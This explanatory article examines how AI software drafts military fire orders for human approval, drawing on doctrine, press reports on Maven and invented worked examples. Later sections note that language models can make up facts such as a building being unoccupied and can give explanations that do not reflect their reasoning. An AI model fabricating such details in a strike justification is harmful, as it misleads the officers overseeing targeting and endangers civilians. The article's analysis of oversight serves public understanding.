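# AI-drafted fire orders and human approval in military targeting

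## What a fire order is and who normally makes it

A fire order is an instruction for a specific weapon or unit to engage a specific target in a specific way. The term comes from artillery, but in a broad sense it also covers missile and air strikes. Traditionally, several members of a military staff work out each order together. Decision-support systems, software that gathers information and recommends actions for a person to accept or reject, have taken over parts of that work. Some now produce drafted fire orders, which have no effect until a person approves them.

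Suppose a radar detects enemy rockets in flight and traces them to a launcher 50 kilometers from a friendly rocket battery. Seconds later, a screen at headquarters shows a completed fire order. It lists the launcher, its grid reference, the battery that will fire, the type and number of rockets, and the time, and it notes that a no-fire area begins two kilometers to the east. The duty officer can approve, change or reject the order, but has little time to decide because the launcher will soon drive away.

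The scene is invented, but its timing is realistic. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, works through an example with a target at that distance. The rocket takes about a minute to arrive. Validating the detection, clearing the airspace, approving the mission and transmitting it take, at best, another one to two minutes. Ezekannagha also says the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled intelligence and targeting software, gives operators "pre-populated targeting packages" to validate, but doesn't say how much of a full order such a package contains.

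The officer's approval could be a decision about the target or consent to a decision that software has in effect already made. Which it is depends largely on what the officer knows, and under the older procedure, most of that knowledge came from the people who prepared the order.

### What the order contains

An older US Army manual chapter, *Delivery of Fires*, defines an artillery fire order as the fire direction officer's decision on whether and how to attack a target. That officer runs the fire direction center, the cell that turns requests for fire into instructions for the guns. The officer can attack at once, wait for another mission to finish, pass the request to a different center, or cancel it.

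A gunnery manual, the U.S. Marine Corps' *FM 6-40*, breaks the order into ten elements:

- the unit that will fire
- the gun that fires the first ranging shots, and how
- the method for working out corrections
- the pattern of bursts on the ground
- special instructions, such as the moment at which all rounds must land
- the number of rounds
- the projectile
- the ammunition lot and propellant charge
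- the fuze
- a target number

The target's location normally arrives with the request. To set restrictions, the officer has to look outside the list and compare that location with the positions of friendly troops and the boundaries that limit where units may fire. An order for an air strike has a different format but must specify the same things: the target, its exact location, the aircraft or missile, the munition, the time, and any restrictions.

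An observer's call for fire is a request, though people outside the field often confuse it with the order. Observers identify themselves, give the target's location and description, and may ask for a type of shell or a number of rounds. Under the U.S. observers' manual, FM 6-30, they can ask for a particular firing unit but cannot assign one. In one of the manual's examples, the observer asks for shells that scatter small bomblets, but the fire direction officer chooses a fuze that bursts a shell in the air instead. The fire direction center then radios the change to the observer.

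The fire direction center sends fire commands to the gun crews, telling them how to point, load and fire the howitzer. Units can set standing defaults for several items in these commands, but *FM 6-40* forbids a default for the quadrant elevation, the vertical angle of the barrel. The center therefore has to announce it every time, and even a crew with permission to fire when ready waits for it.

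Defaults also fill much of the fire order, a practice that long predates AI. The officer announces only the number of rounds, which must always be stated, and anything that differs from the unit's standard. In the manual's example, a platoon that hears only "immediate suppression" fires two volleys of high explosive with airburst fuzes.

### Who does the work

The targeting cycle runs from finding a target, through deciding and striking, to assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for operations involving several military services, divides it into six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, decision and assignment of forces, execution, and assessment.

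Deliberate targeting applies these phases in advance to targets that planners know about. Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear or become reachable too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Its steps are shorter: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Counterfire, fire aimed at enemy artillery within minutes of locating it, is usually dynamic when it responds to an enemy salvo. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) contains the detailed US procedures, but ALSSA, the inter-service doctrine center that produced it, restricts their distribution. The public account is therefore based mostly on general doctrine, which describes how the work should be done and can't show how well a tired staff does it.

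A **sensor** starts the process. For counterfire, it is most often the Q-53 radar, which computes where a projectile came from. In the Lieber Institute article, Ezekannagha stresses that the radar locates the firing point at one moment but does not show what surrounds it or whether the weapon is still there.

For a planned target, an **intelligence analyst** builds an electronic folder on what the object is, what it does for the enemy and which part of it matters, and a certified analyst measures the exact aim point. The intelligence analyst also seeks positive identification, which means confirming from observed characteristics, such as appearance or electronic emissions, that the object is what the staff believes it is. If the risk of a mistake is high, or the object may also serve civilians, the commander can ask other intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep this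 step optional because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The commander can proceed despite an agency's doubts.

The **fires cell**, the staff section that coordinates attacks by artillery, missiles and aircraft, checks the target against the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement. Those rules are orders that set when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, and they can be stricter than the law. The cell must also find out where friendly troops and aircraft are. It can't clear a mission alone because other people control the airspace, and this coordination takes a good part of the available time.

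The target must also not be on the no-strike list. The intelligence staff maintains this list of places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Germany recorded a reservation in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), that a place may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking it does not always break the law. A more worrying problem is that a building missing from the list may still be a school.

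A weapon specialist, or **weaponeer**, works out which munition, and how many, would do the damage the commander wants. The calculation accounts for the target's size, shape and hardness and how the weapon will arrive. For a planned target, the staff normally wants several solutions for each aim point, ranked by effectiveness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that each estimate applies to one pairing of weapon and target under particular conditions, and that small variations can make it inaccurate. Anyone who proposes to choose a weapon by looking up similar past strikes has to account for those variations.

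Trained and certified staff add a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. When concern about this harm exceeds criteria set for the theater, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Under US doctrine, the decision to strike may not come "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

Staffs have long used software to estimate blast effects, likely civilian harm and the odds of destroying a target, as the defense analyst Vincent Carchidi points out in Forecast International's *AI in Iran*.

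A **legal adviser** reviews the choice of target and forces for compliance with the law and the rules of engagement, but the **commander** decides. The commander also bears command responsibility, a legal liability for crimes by subordinates that the commander failed to prevent or punish.

Commanders ordinarily approve work that other people have drafted. In deliberate targeting, the staff submits a prioritized list of targets, and the commander approves it, approves it with changes or rejects it. An officer reviewing an AI-drafted fire order on a screen has the same three options. The difference is that a person may not have prepared the draft.

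The **firing unit** also does some checking. Its planners may have newer data on their weapons than the staff used, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the staff to send its reasoning along with the task. The engaging force also has to identify the target before firing and keep watching for changes that affect the decision. A pilot may be able to see the target, but a howitzer crew usually can't, and the checks closest to the guns are of the arithmetic. In a fire direction center that works by hand, two soldiers keep separate firing charts and compare them, which catches a wrong bearing but not a wrong target.

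The last step is **battle damage assessment**, in which analysts determine what the strike hit and what effect it had. They also look at how the munition performed and at any harm to civilians. Staffs often delay or omit this assessment, according to Ezekannagha, and when they do, they may never learn that the folder was wrong.

This long chain is much more typical of planned strikes than urgent ones. Dynamic targeting keeps the same general standard of care but accepts less detail, as long as there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. It can also involve far fewer people. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find, identify, track and strike a target by itself, after what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "much abbreviated" process of coordination and approval. Comparing AI drafting with the full staff procedure would therefore make the old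 way of working look more thorough than it is in the most urgent cases.

### The three legal duties

Much of this checking helps meet duties under the law of armed conflict. *The Law of Targeting*, a legal analysis of fictional conflicts, lists distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack among the rules that apply. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three rules. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war doctrine contains versions of these rules.

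*Distinction* means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilian objects are off limits, and so are civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test concerns what the attacker expected at the time of the decision, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

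*Precaution* is a duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Positive identification bears on distinction, and the weaponeer's choice of munition bears on precaution. The collateral damage estimate supplies only one side of the proportionality comparison. Somebody still has to judge the military advantage of destroying this launcher today. The order has no field for that judgment, so it can have the right grid reference, a suitable munition and an accurate estimate and still be unlawful.

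### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about military AI usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A human is *in the loop* if they must act before the weapon fires. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon will fire without further permission and they can only stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if they have no role once the weapon is active.

A drafted fire order keeps a human in the loop because nothing happens until a person approves it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. But these terms are coarse, because they describe whether a person is involved at the moment of firing and leave out what that person knows, how long they have, and who did the work beforehand. The duty officer with the rocket battery is in the loop for the launch, but quite possibly nobody was in the loop for the choice of rocket.

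When a staff assembled an order by hand, several people examined the target, often while doing some other job. A weaponeer who needs to know how thick a roof is has to look at the building. A lawyer who reads the folder may ask why the photographs are so old. Each person who handled the order had a chance to catch an error, though a staff can certainly pass one along unnoticed. Doctrine gives no figures on how often this process stopped a bad strike.

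Computers began to remove some of that handling decades ago. *Delivery of Fires* describes TACFIRE, the US Army's Cold War artillery computer, as "simply a device that produces a fire order". TACFIRE applied criteria that the staff had entered beforehand, such as which munitions to hold back and how much damage to seek, and the officer could override them. *Delivery of Fires* warns that guidance that was sound in the morning could become "dangerously wrong" as the battle changed, and that a staff working by hand was much less likely to overlook the need to update it. Software that drafts the whole order removes more of the work, so the person approving the order has to notice whatever the analyst or the weaponeer would have noticed while doing that work.

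## How software drafts a fire order from past engagements

To put a finished order on the duty officer's screen, software has to turn a radar fix into a target, choose a weapon, check the shot against airspace and protected places, and send the result to someone who may approve it. No public source documents one system doing all of this, so the sequence below combines functions of several systems. There is little public evidence for one stage, the comparison with past engagements.

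Most of the available detail concerns the Maven Smart System, which outsiders know mainly through demonstrations, company documents, interviews and press reports. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, the data company that builds Maven, declined to comment on its performance in the war with Iran. No error rate for Maven's weapon recommendations is public.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | An error that can enter |
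|---|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Radar fixes, images, intercepts, unit positions | One shared map | An old position looks current |
| Detection and labelling | Images and signals | A labelled object with a confidence score | A fuel truck gets the label "launcher" |
| Nomination and ranking | Labelled objects, the commander's priorities | A queue of proposed targets | A doubtful label reaches the top because that type of target matters so much |
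| Comparison with past engagements | The target's features, records of earlier strikes | The most similar strikes | The cases differ in something nobody recorded |
| Weapon recommendation | Similar strikes, stocks, unit positions | A ranked list of weapons | The ranking favors speed over a less destructive option |
| Airspace and legal checks | Flight paths, boundaries, the no-strike list | A clearance, warning or block | A school is missing from the list |
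| Filling in the order | Results of all earlier stages | The draft | Guesses and measurements look alike on the form |
| Routing | The draft, rules on who may approve it | A request on someone's screen | The approver lacks the information to judge it |

Modest error rates add up over a sequence this long. If every stage were right 95 percent of the time and errors were independent, about one draft in three would contain at least one error. In practice errors are not independent, because a wrong label at the second stage spoils everything after it. Still, a high test score for one component is weak evidence that the finished draft is correct.

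### From sensor data to a ranked target

US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the think tank CSIS, which takes the figure from Katrina Manson's book on the program. Such data include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to gather them from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" such systems. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version was fully operational (*Strategy and AI, Part I*, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026).

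Putting everything on one map frees analysts to think about the data instead of collecting it, but it can also hide how much the data differ. A radar fix from two minutes ago and a satellite detection from yesterday may appear as the same kind of icon. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of the limits of military decision-support software, describes a related problem in which one sensor can flood the system with reports from a single area, so that both people and computers give that area too much weight. A friendly unit with a bad radio link may be missing from the map or shown in the wrong place.

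The US Army's TITAN (Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node), a ground station that combines data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors, does similar work closer to the guns. Ezekannagha writes in the Lieber Institute article that TITAN can combine a fix from the Q-53 radar with corroborating intelligence, a confidence assessment and targeting parameters in a structured recommendation. This would give the duty officer a second reason to believe that a launcher is there. But the description draws largely on program materials, which set out what TITAN should do, not how well it does it. Corroboration can also mislead when the reports aren't independent, for example if an analyst labels a blurry vehicle a launcher because the radar pointed there.

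Computer-vision models usually do the detection and labelling, having learned to recognize objects from large numbers of labelled images. Maven draws a yellow box around each potential target, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, by the targeting officer Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, describes how one US Army corps used a Maven tool to search satellite images for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The analysts' choices were used to improve the model. In one exercise, the organizers added thousands of detections to an area to put the analysts under stress.

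These models often perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. Probasco and colleagues note that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, reports that soldiers saw an algorithm's performance drop as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. That improvement depended on someone noticing the drop, and operators can't always see that a model has become less accurate.

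Ukraine's Defense Ministry builds its shared picture with Delta, a system that takes in data from drones, the Zvook acoustic sensor network, and Griselda, a tool that extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian developers prefer small models that they can retrain quickly, and that people still decide whether to engage. Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* reports that the head of the ministry's AI center said in April 2026 that AI can automate "parts of the kill chain". These public reports don't show that Ukrainian software drafts fire orders from past engagements.

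Once an object has a label, the software ranks it by how urgently someone should see it. Maven uses machine learning and fixed rules to produce this queue. In Chabrier-Montijo's corps, staff then checked the targets against three documents that the commander had already approved. One listed the most important targets, another set standards for selecting targets, and the third, the attack guidance matrix, gave guidance for attacking them. A ranking of this kind combines how likely the label is to be right with how much the target would matter if it were. A possible air-defense launcher may reasonably rank above a definite truck, but an officer who sees only the launcher's place in the queue may mistake its importance for certainty that it is a launcher.

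### How a weapon gets into the draft

The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated how Maven helps choose a weapon. A user selects a detected target and sees nearby aircraft or other strike assets, which the software can rank. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same screen. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to help choose weapons in that campaign. But software can calculate time, distance and fuel from current positions, without data from earlier strikes.

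According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Guardian reported that Palantir's Maven system recommends specific weapons, taking into account stockpiles and past performance against similar targets. The Decoder cites no source for this beyond the Guardian and gives no example of such a recommendation.

"Past performance" could mean averages, such as how often a certain missile has disabled a certain kind of vehicle. Weaponeers already use such estimates. It could also mean prior-engagement matching, in which the software might find individual past engagements with similar targets and recommend what worked in them. Probasco notes that Maven can store battle damage assessments, so it could plausibly do either. However, no official account connects those stored assessments to the weapon recommendations, and Chabrier-Montijo describes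 staff applying the commander's matrix, which is a set of rules rather than a search through old cases.

The ranking of strike assets has been shown publicly, while the evidence for the use of past performance comes from a press report. The idea that any fielded system fills in a whole order by copying its closest precedent is an inference.

Software can also draft a fire order without using past engagements. Project Shrike, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed with a US Army AI center, finds targets in live drone video and computes a firing solution for the artillery. An operator accepts or rejects the solution. *AI, drones help Soldiers speed up artillery missions* (Mueller, 2025) describes a demonstration of Shrike to Pennsylvania National Guard leaders in July 2025. Shrike's calculations depend on data that the drone sends about itself. Manufacturers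 implement the standard for these data differently, so the developers check each feed and write adapters for the nonstandard ones. A mistake in an adapter could shift every target location that Shrike computes from that drone model.

Records of past engagements can show changes in a weapon's performance that a formula does not account for. Formulas estimate a weapon's effect under assumed conditions, while a record of last week's strikes may show that a guided rocket has started to miss because the enemy is jamming its navigation. An experienced fires officer would remember that and choose another weapon. Software that matches new targets to past engagements could give the same information to an officer who arrived yesterday, provided that the records contain it.

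### Clearance, form-filling and routing

Before anyone fires, the rocket's path has to be free of friendly aircraft. The US military also has software for this called ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution), a project of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It uses data from existing command systems to build a live picture of the airspace, predicts how others will use that airspace, and alerts firing units to conflicts. Ezekannagha writes in the Lieber Institute article that joint exercises have shown it can coordinate air and ground fires. But airspace data are often scattered across systems or updated by hand, and if nobody has entered a drone, the picture looks clear even when the drone is in the rocket's path.

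The legal check includes testing whether a grid reference falls inside a listed no-strike area, which software can do easily, and judging whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, which is a very different task. Press reports suggest that Maven also produces text on legal questions. According to The Decoder, The Guardian reported that Maven uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites Military Times for the claim that Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike. Neither The Decoder nor Drone Wars UK gives an example of the text, so its quality is impossible to assess. The risk is that the file contains a fluent paragraph on proportionality although nobody has weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

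The software then fills in the order mostly by copying. It takes the location from the detection, the weapon from the recommendation and the restrictions from the checks. Artillery units have long used standing defaults for much of this, but a crew knows its own defaults. A value that software picked for this one target looks the same as one that a person measured, so unless the form marks the difference, the officer can't tell which fields to check again.

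A newer American project may automate more of the sequence. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which uses AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology. The agents do not select or strike targets autonomously, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department did not say in the announcement whether the options include a choice of weapon or whether the agents consult past strikes.

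In the last stage, the draft goes to a person and, after approval, to the guns. The Army has demonstrated the electronic path several times. In a January 2023 exercise described by the Field Artillery Association, a cell of the 18th Airborne Corps passed targets from Maven to the fire-control computer of an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. The cell also passed a target through an air operations center to a B-52 crew, who dropped live bombs on a range in North Carolina. In a later exercise in the same series, a rocket-launcher unit received targeting data through Maven while it trained to load and deploy its launcher from a cargo plane, according to the Department of War. These exercises show that the data arrive, but not how carefully anyone reviewed them.

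The scope of the human approval also matters, because approving a target covers less than approving an order. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defense publisher, that parts of the process can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, adds that in trials a soldier gave this approval through a phone or tablet link. If the soldier sees a vehicle and a location but not the munition, no human reviews the choice of munition at that step.

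### A worked example

To illustrate matching with invented numbers, suppose the software stores five past engagements, each described by four features: the type of target, its range from the firing unit, the ground around it and its distance from the nearest no-fire area. The new detection is the duty officer's rocket launcher, 50 kilometers away on industrial ground, with a no-fire area 2 kilometers to the east.

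| Past engagement | Target | Range (km) | Ground | No-fire area (km) | Weapon used | Recorded result | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rocket launcher | 45 | Industrial | 2.5 | 2 rockets | Hit | 0.95 |
| B | Rocket launcher | 30 | Open | 4.0 | 4 rockets | Destroyed | 0.55 |
| C | Supply truck | 50 | Industrial | 1.0 | 1 rocket | Hit | 0.70 |
| D | Towed howitzer | 20 | Woodland | 3.0 | 3 rockets | Not assessed | 0.30 |
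| E | Radar | 60 | Open | 2.0 | 2 rockets | Missed | 0.45 |

For target type and ground, a match counts as a difference of 0 and a mismatch as 1. The software divides the gap in range by 50 kilometers and the gap in distance to the no-fire area by 5 kilometers, which puts all four differences on a similar scale. It then averages them and subtracts the average from 1. For engagement A:

score = 1 − (0 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.95

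Engagement A is the closest match, so the software copies its weapon, two rockets, into the draft and adds the new launcher's location and a new time.

Suppose a warehouse stands 60 meters from the launcher. It is empty on Monday, but by Thursday forty displaced people are sleeping in it and nobody has told headquarters. The target type, the 50-kilometer range, the terrain and the no-fire area are unchanged, so the score stays at 0.95 and the draft still proposes two rockets. The duty officer sees the same screen on both days, although the strike might be lawful on Monday and a serious violation on Thursday.

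Recording the fact doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the staff learn about the families and draw a no-fire area that covers the warehouse and the launcher. The distance to the nearest no-fire area falls to zero, which lowers A's score to 0.85. That is well above C's 0.70, so the software still proposes two rockets. The matching formula treats the distance to a no-fire area as one of four similarities, so the other three can outweigh it. A separate check has to be able to block the draft whatever the score.

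Real software would use more features and probably a more sophisticated measure of similarity. This would produce fewer bad matches, but no measure can account for facts missing from the data.

### What the records leave out

Every row in the example ends with a weapon. If the staff found a launcher beside an apartment block last month and held fire, the case isn't in the table because there was no engagement. A search of past strikes can therefore suggest firing two rockets or four, but it can't suggest holding fire. Developers could fix this by storing rejected targets along with the reasons for rejecting them, but busy officers would have to write those reasons down.

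The records also contain more examples of targets that are easy to find. Probasco and colleagues point out that some opponents avoid intelligence collection better than others, and that an enemy tries hardest to hide its most valuable weapons, which are often rare anyway. When a new type of launcher first appears, the closest match in the records may be a different machine. Simulated engagements can fill some gaps. They are more reliable for a missile's flight than for human behavior, such as where frightened people will take shelter, because engineers understand the physics of flight and can test the simulation.

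In the result column, "hit" may mean only that the rocket landed where someone aimed it. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, explains in a Modern War Institute article that to "destroy" a target means to damage it so badly that it cannot perform its main function for the rest of the mission. A launcher with burned tires and a working launch tube could count as a hit and fire again that night. Engagement A, the source of the draft, has this ambiguous entry.

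The damage assessment column is often empty because staffs delay or skip the assessment. The gaps are unlikely to be random. A burning launcher in an open field is easier to assess than a collapsed building in a town, so the recorded cases may look better than the rest. If staff assess 40 of 100 strikes and find 36 successful, the database shows a success rate of 90 percent. If only half of the other 60 worked, the true rate is 66 percent. Harm to civilians is even easier to miss, and outside groups have tried to supply some of the evidence. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early US use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm.

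Places change faster than the files that describe them, as the warehouse shows, and opponents also change things on purpose. Suppose a rocket destroys a plywood launcher and nobody notices that it was a decoy. The strike is recorded as a success against a real launcher, but its recorded features describe where the enemy puts decoys. The software will then rate similar places as strong matches in later drafts. Software can sometimes detect decoys or camouflage that fool the human eye, as CSIS reports from Ukraine, but the recognition models need continuous updates with battlefield data to stay accurate.

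Matching can also create the precedents that later drafts are based on. When the officer approves the draft based on engagement A, the new strike becomes engagement F, with two rockets and perhaps another "hit". The next launcher on industrial ground then has two close precedents for using two rockets. After ten repetitions there may be a dozen, and an officer who looks them up will see what seems to be broad experience, although it all goes back to one person's choice in one case. Nobody tried a single rocket, so the records can't show whether one would have been enough and put fewer people at risk. This follows from how matching works; public sources contain no observed case from a targeting system, but they reveal little about the records.

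A similar loop could affect detection. If analysts under pressure accept doubtful labels, and developers train the next model on those acceptances, the model will repeat the analysts' mistakes. Having someone independently check a sample of cases, without time pressure, would help reveal both problems.

### Scores and generated text

The 0.95 in the example is a measure of resemblance on a scale that the designer chose, not a probability. If the designer had divided the gap in range by 10 kilometers instead of 50, engagement A would have scored 0.85 with no change on the ground. The score doesn't show whether the launcher is still there or whether two rockets would destroy it.

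A detection model's confidence score comes closer to a probability, but only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Of 200 objects that a calibrated model labels "launcher" with a score of 0.9, about 180 are launchers. If only 140 are, the officer should read 0.9 as 0.7. Checking this requires 200 cases in which someone later established what the object was, and calibration measured on a training range may not hold in a new country or in snow.

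Probasco and colleagues suggest that software could more honestly report that unrest followed in 90 percent of recorded cases with the same indicators, instead of giving a 90 percent chance of an uprising. The duty officer might then see "two earlier strikes on launchers, two hits, one launcher confirmed destroyed". That accurately describes what the database contains, which is a much weaker basis for a decision than the officer would infer from a figure of 0.95.

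In Maven, language models answer questions about documents, help analysts develop courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections, according to CSIS, which identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude. During the Iran campaign, Defense Department users consumed 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, a day, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Public sources do not establish that a language model chooses the weapon or fills in the order.

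Crifasi warns that a general-purpose model does not really understand doctrinal terms such as "destroy". Current models can probably recite the definition, but applying it is harder because it requires facts about the target's condition that the records often lack. A language model may supply a plausible fact where there is none. Models also make up reasons for their answers. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which a model's explanation did not reflect how it had reached its answer, and other work in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

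Agents could pass these mistakes on, because one agent's output may become another's input. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* also relays a theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. Sikka argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it must fail on tasks that need more. The objection is weak here, because an agent can generate more tokens or hand the arithmetic to ordinary software. In the same article, an unnamed Defense Department security official with no direct role in Agent Network raises a more practical worry, calling it a major challenge to keep track of how every agent performs.

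In the warehouse case, a language model that had to explain the draft might write that two rockets are suitable because the site is industrial and unoccupied. The model would have taken "industrial" from the record but made up "unoccupied", which is the detail the duty officer most needs to check.

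## How an approved draft differs from a weapon that fires on its own

Suppose a phone call takes the duty officer away for ten minutes while the draft for two rockets is on the screen. No rockets are fired, the draft expires, and the targeted launcher drives off. If the staff had instead sent an autonomous weapon to hunt launchers in that area, it would have attacked whatever it classified as a launcher, even while the officer was away.

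An approved draft and a weapon that fires on its own have opposite defaults. US policy classifies weapons by a related test, whether an operator or the weapon selects the target.

### The categories in Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, the system can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised systems, which can attack without an operator's approval but allow the operator to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

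A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself onto the target, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. A missile that switches on its seeker after launch can also qualify, if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen target will be in view. If the operator chooses a group of targets, it must be a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

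A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval. Neither do supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases or crewed ships, provided that the weapons don't select people as targets.

Software that only recommends falls largely outside these rules. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, however autonomous they are, and a program that fills in a form doesn't fire anything. Even if officials treated the program, the launcher and the rockets as one weapon system, the directive lists pointing out possible targets as a semi-autonomous function, so no senior review would follow. The exclusion may not hold in every case, because the directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system"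 to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. The directive also excludes unguided munitions, so an approved draft for ordinary howitzer shells could end in a strike that the directive probably doesn't cover at any point.

The definitions here date from 2023 and may have changed already or may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that early September deadline.

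### What happens when nobody acts

| | Drafted fire order | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Unsupervised autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | Software proposes it and a person accepts it | The weapon, within limits that people set | The weapon, within limits that people set |
| If nobody acts | Nothing fires | The weapon fires | The weapon fires |
| When a person exercises judgment | Shortly before firing, about a particular target | Before activation, about a type of target, an area and a period, and then while watching | Before activation only |
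| What a person can stop | The order, until launch | An engagement under way, if the operator notices in time | Usually nothing after launch |
| What record can remain | The draft, the decision, the approver's name and the time | The activation, the sensor data and any intervention | The activation and whatever data the weapon sent back |

A supervised automatic gun gives people more control in one respect, because its operator can stop it in the middle of an engagement. An officer who has approved a rocket usually can't call it back during its minute of flight. But reviewing a draft gives someone the chance to consider the specific launcher and its location just before anything fires, whereas people who activate an autonomous weapon have to judge in advance what it may encounter.

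The draft can also leave a better record if the software stores it, because investigators could then compare what the officer saw with what was at the target. But a log entry showing that someone pressed "approve" at 14:03 is not evidence that they read the draft. An autonomous weapon that stores its sensor data might also leave more to investigate than a one-line draft.

The default, meaning what happens to a proposed strike if the officer does nothing, has the largest practical effect. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes in one night, ten of them wrong, and the officer has time to examine 40. Four of those 40 are wrong, and the officer catches all four. If every strike needs approval, 36 correct strikes go ahead and the 60 unexamined ones lapse, 54 of them correct. If every strike goes ahead unless the officer vetoes it, 96 go ahead, six of them wrong.

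Reversing the default therefore adds 54 good strikes and six wrong ones. A ship's captain facing incoming missiles might gladly accept that trade, but if the targets are buildings in a town, the six wrong strikes could kill six families.

Now suppose the officer, reluctant to lose 54 good targets, approves the remaining 60 drafts unread. The six wrong strikes go ahead here too, even though a person approved each one. Requiring approval protects people only if officers don't approve drafts they haven't read.

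### Cases near the line

When an officer approves fifty drafts with one click, the default is still that nothing fires without approval. An officer with one minute for the batch has an average of 1.2 seconds per strike. The directive would probably count all fifty targets as selected by an operator, even if the officer had opened only three of the files, because it defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement and sets no minimum for what the operator must know about them.

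A system that drafts fire orders for approval becomes a weapon that fires on its own if targets can be added to the list after the officer approves it. An officer who approves fifty listed launchers has chosen fifty individual targets. If the approval also covers any launcher the software finds before dawn, the officer has approved a type of target, and the software selects the additional launchers.

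A draft that releases itself after thirty seconds unless someone vetoes it is effectively no longer a draft. The software and the launcher together select and engage the target, and the officer can only interrupt, which fits the definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The exemption for local defense would be hard to apply because it covers intercepting an attack, and the target here is an enemy launcher 50 kilometers away. Three senior officials would therefore have to approve the system before development and again before fielding.

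A programmer might create this arrangement by changing one setting. The directive requires a new review when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous, but someone must first recognize that an update to headquarters software counts as a modification to a rocket launcher.

A draft can also assign an autonomous munition. The officer approves an order that looks like any other, but it sends a drone to circle over a valley and dive onto any launcher it finds. The approval activates the drone, which then selects the target itself. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and attack enemy radars in the early 1990s.

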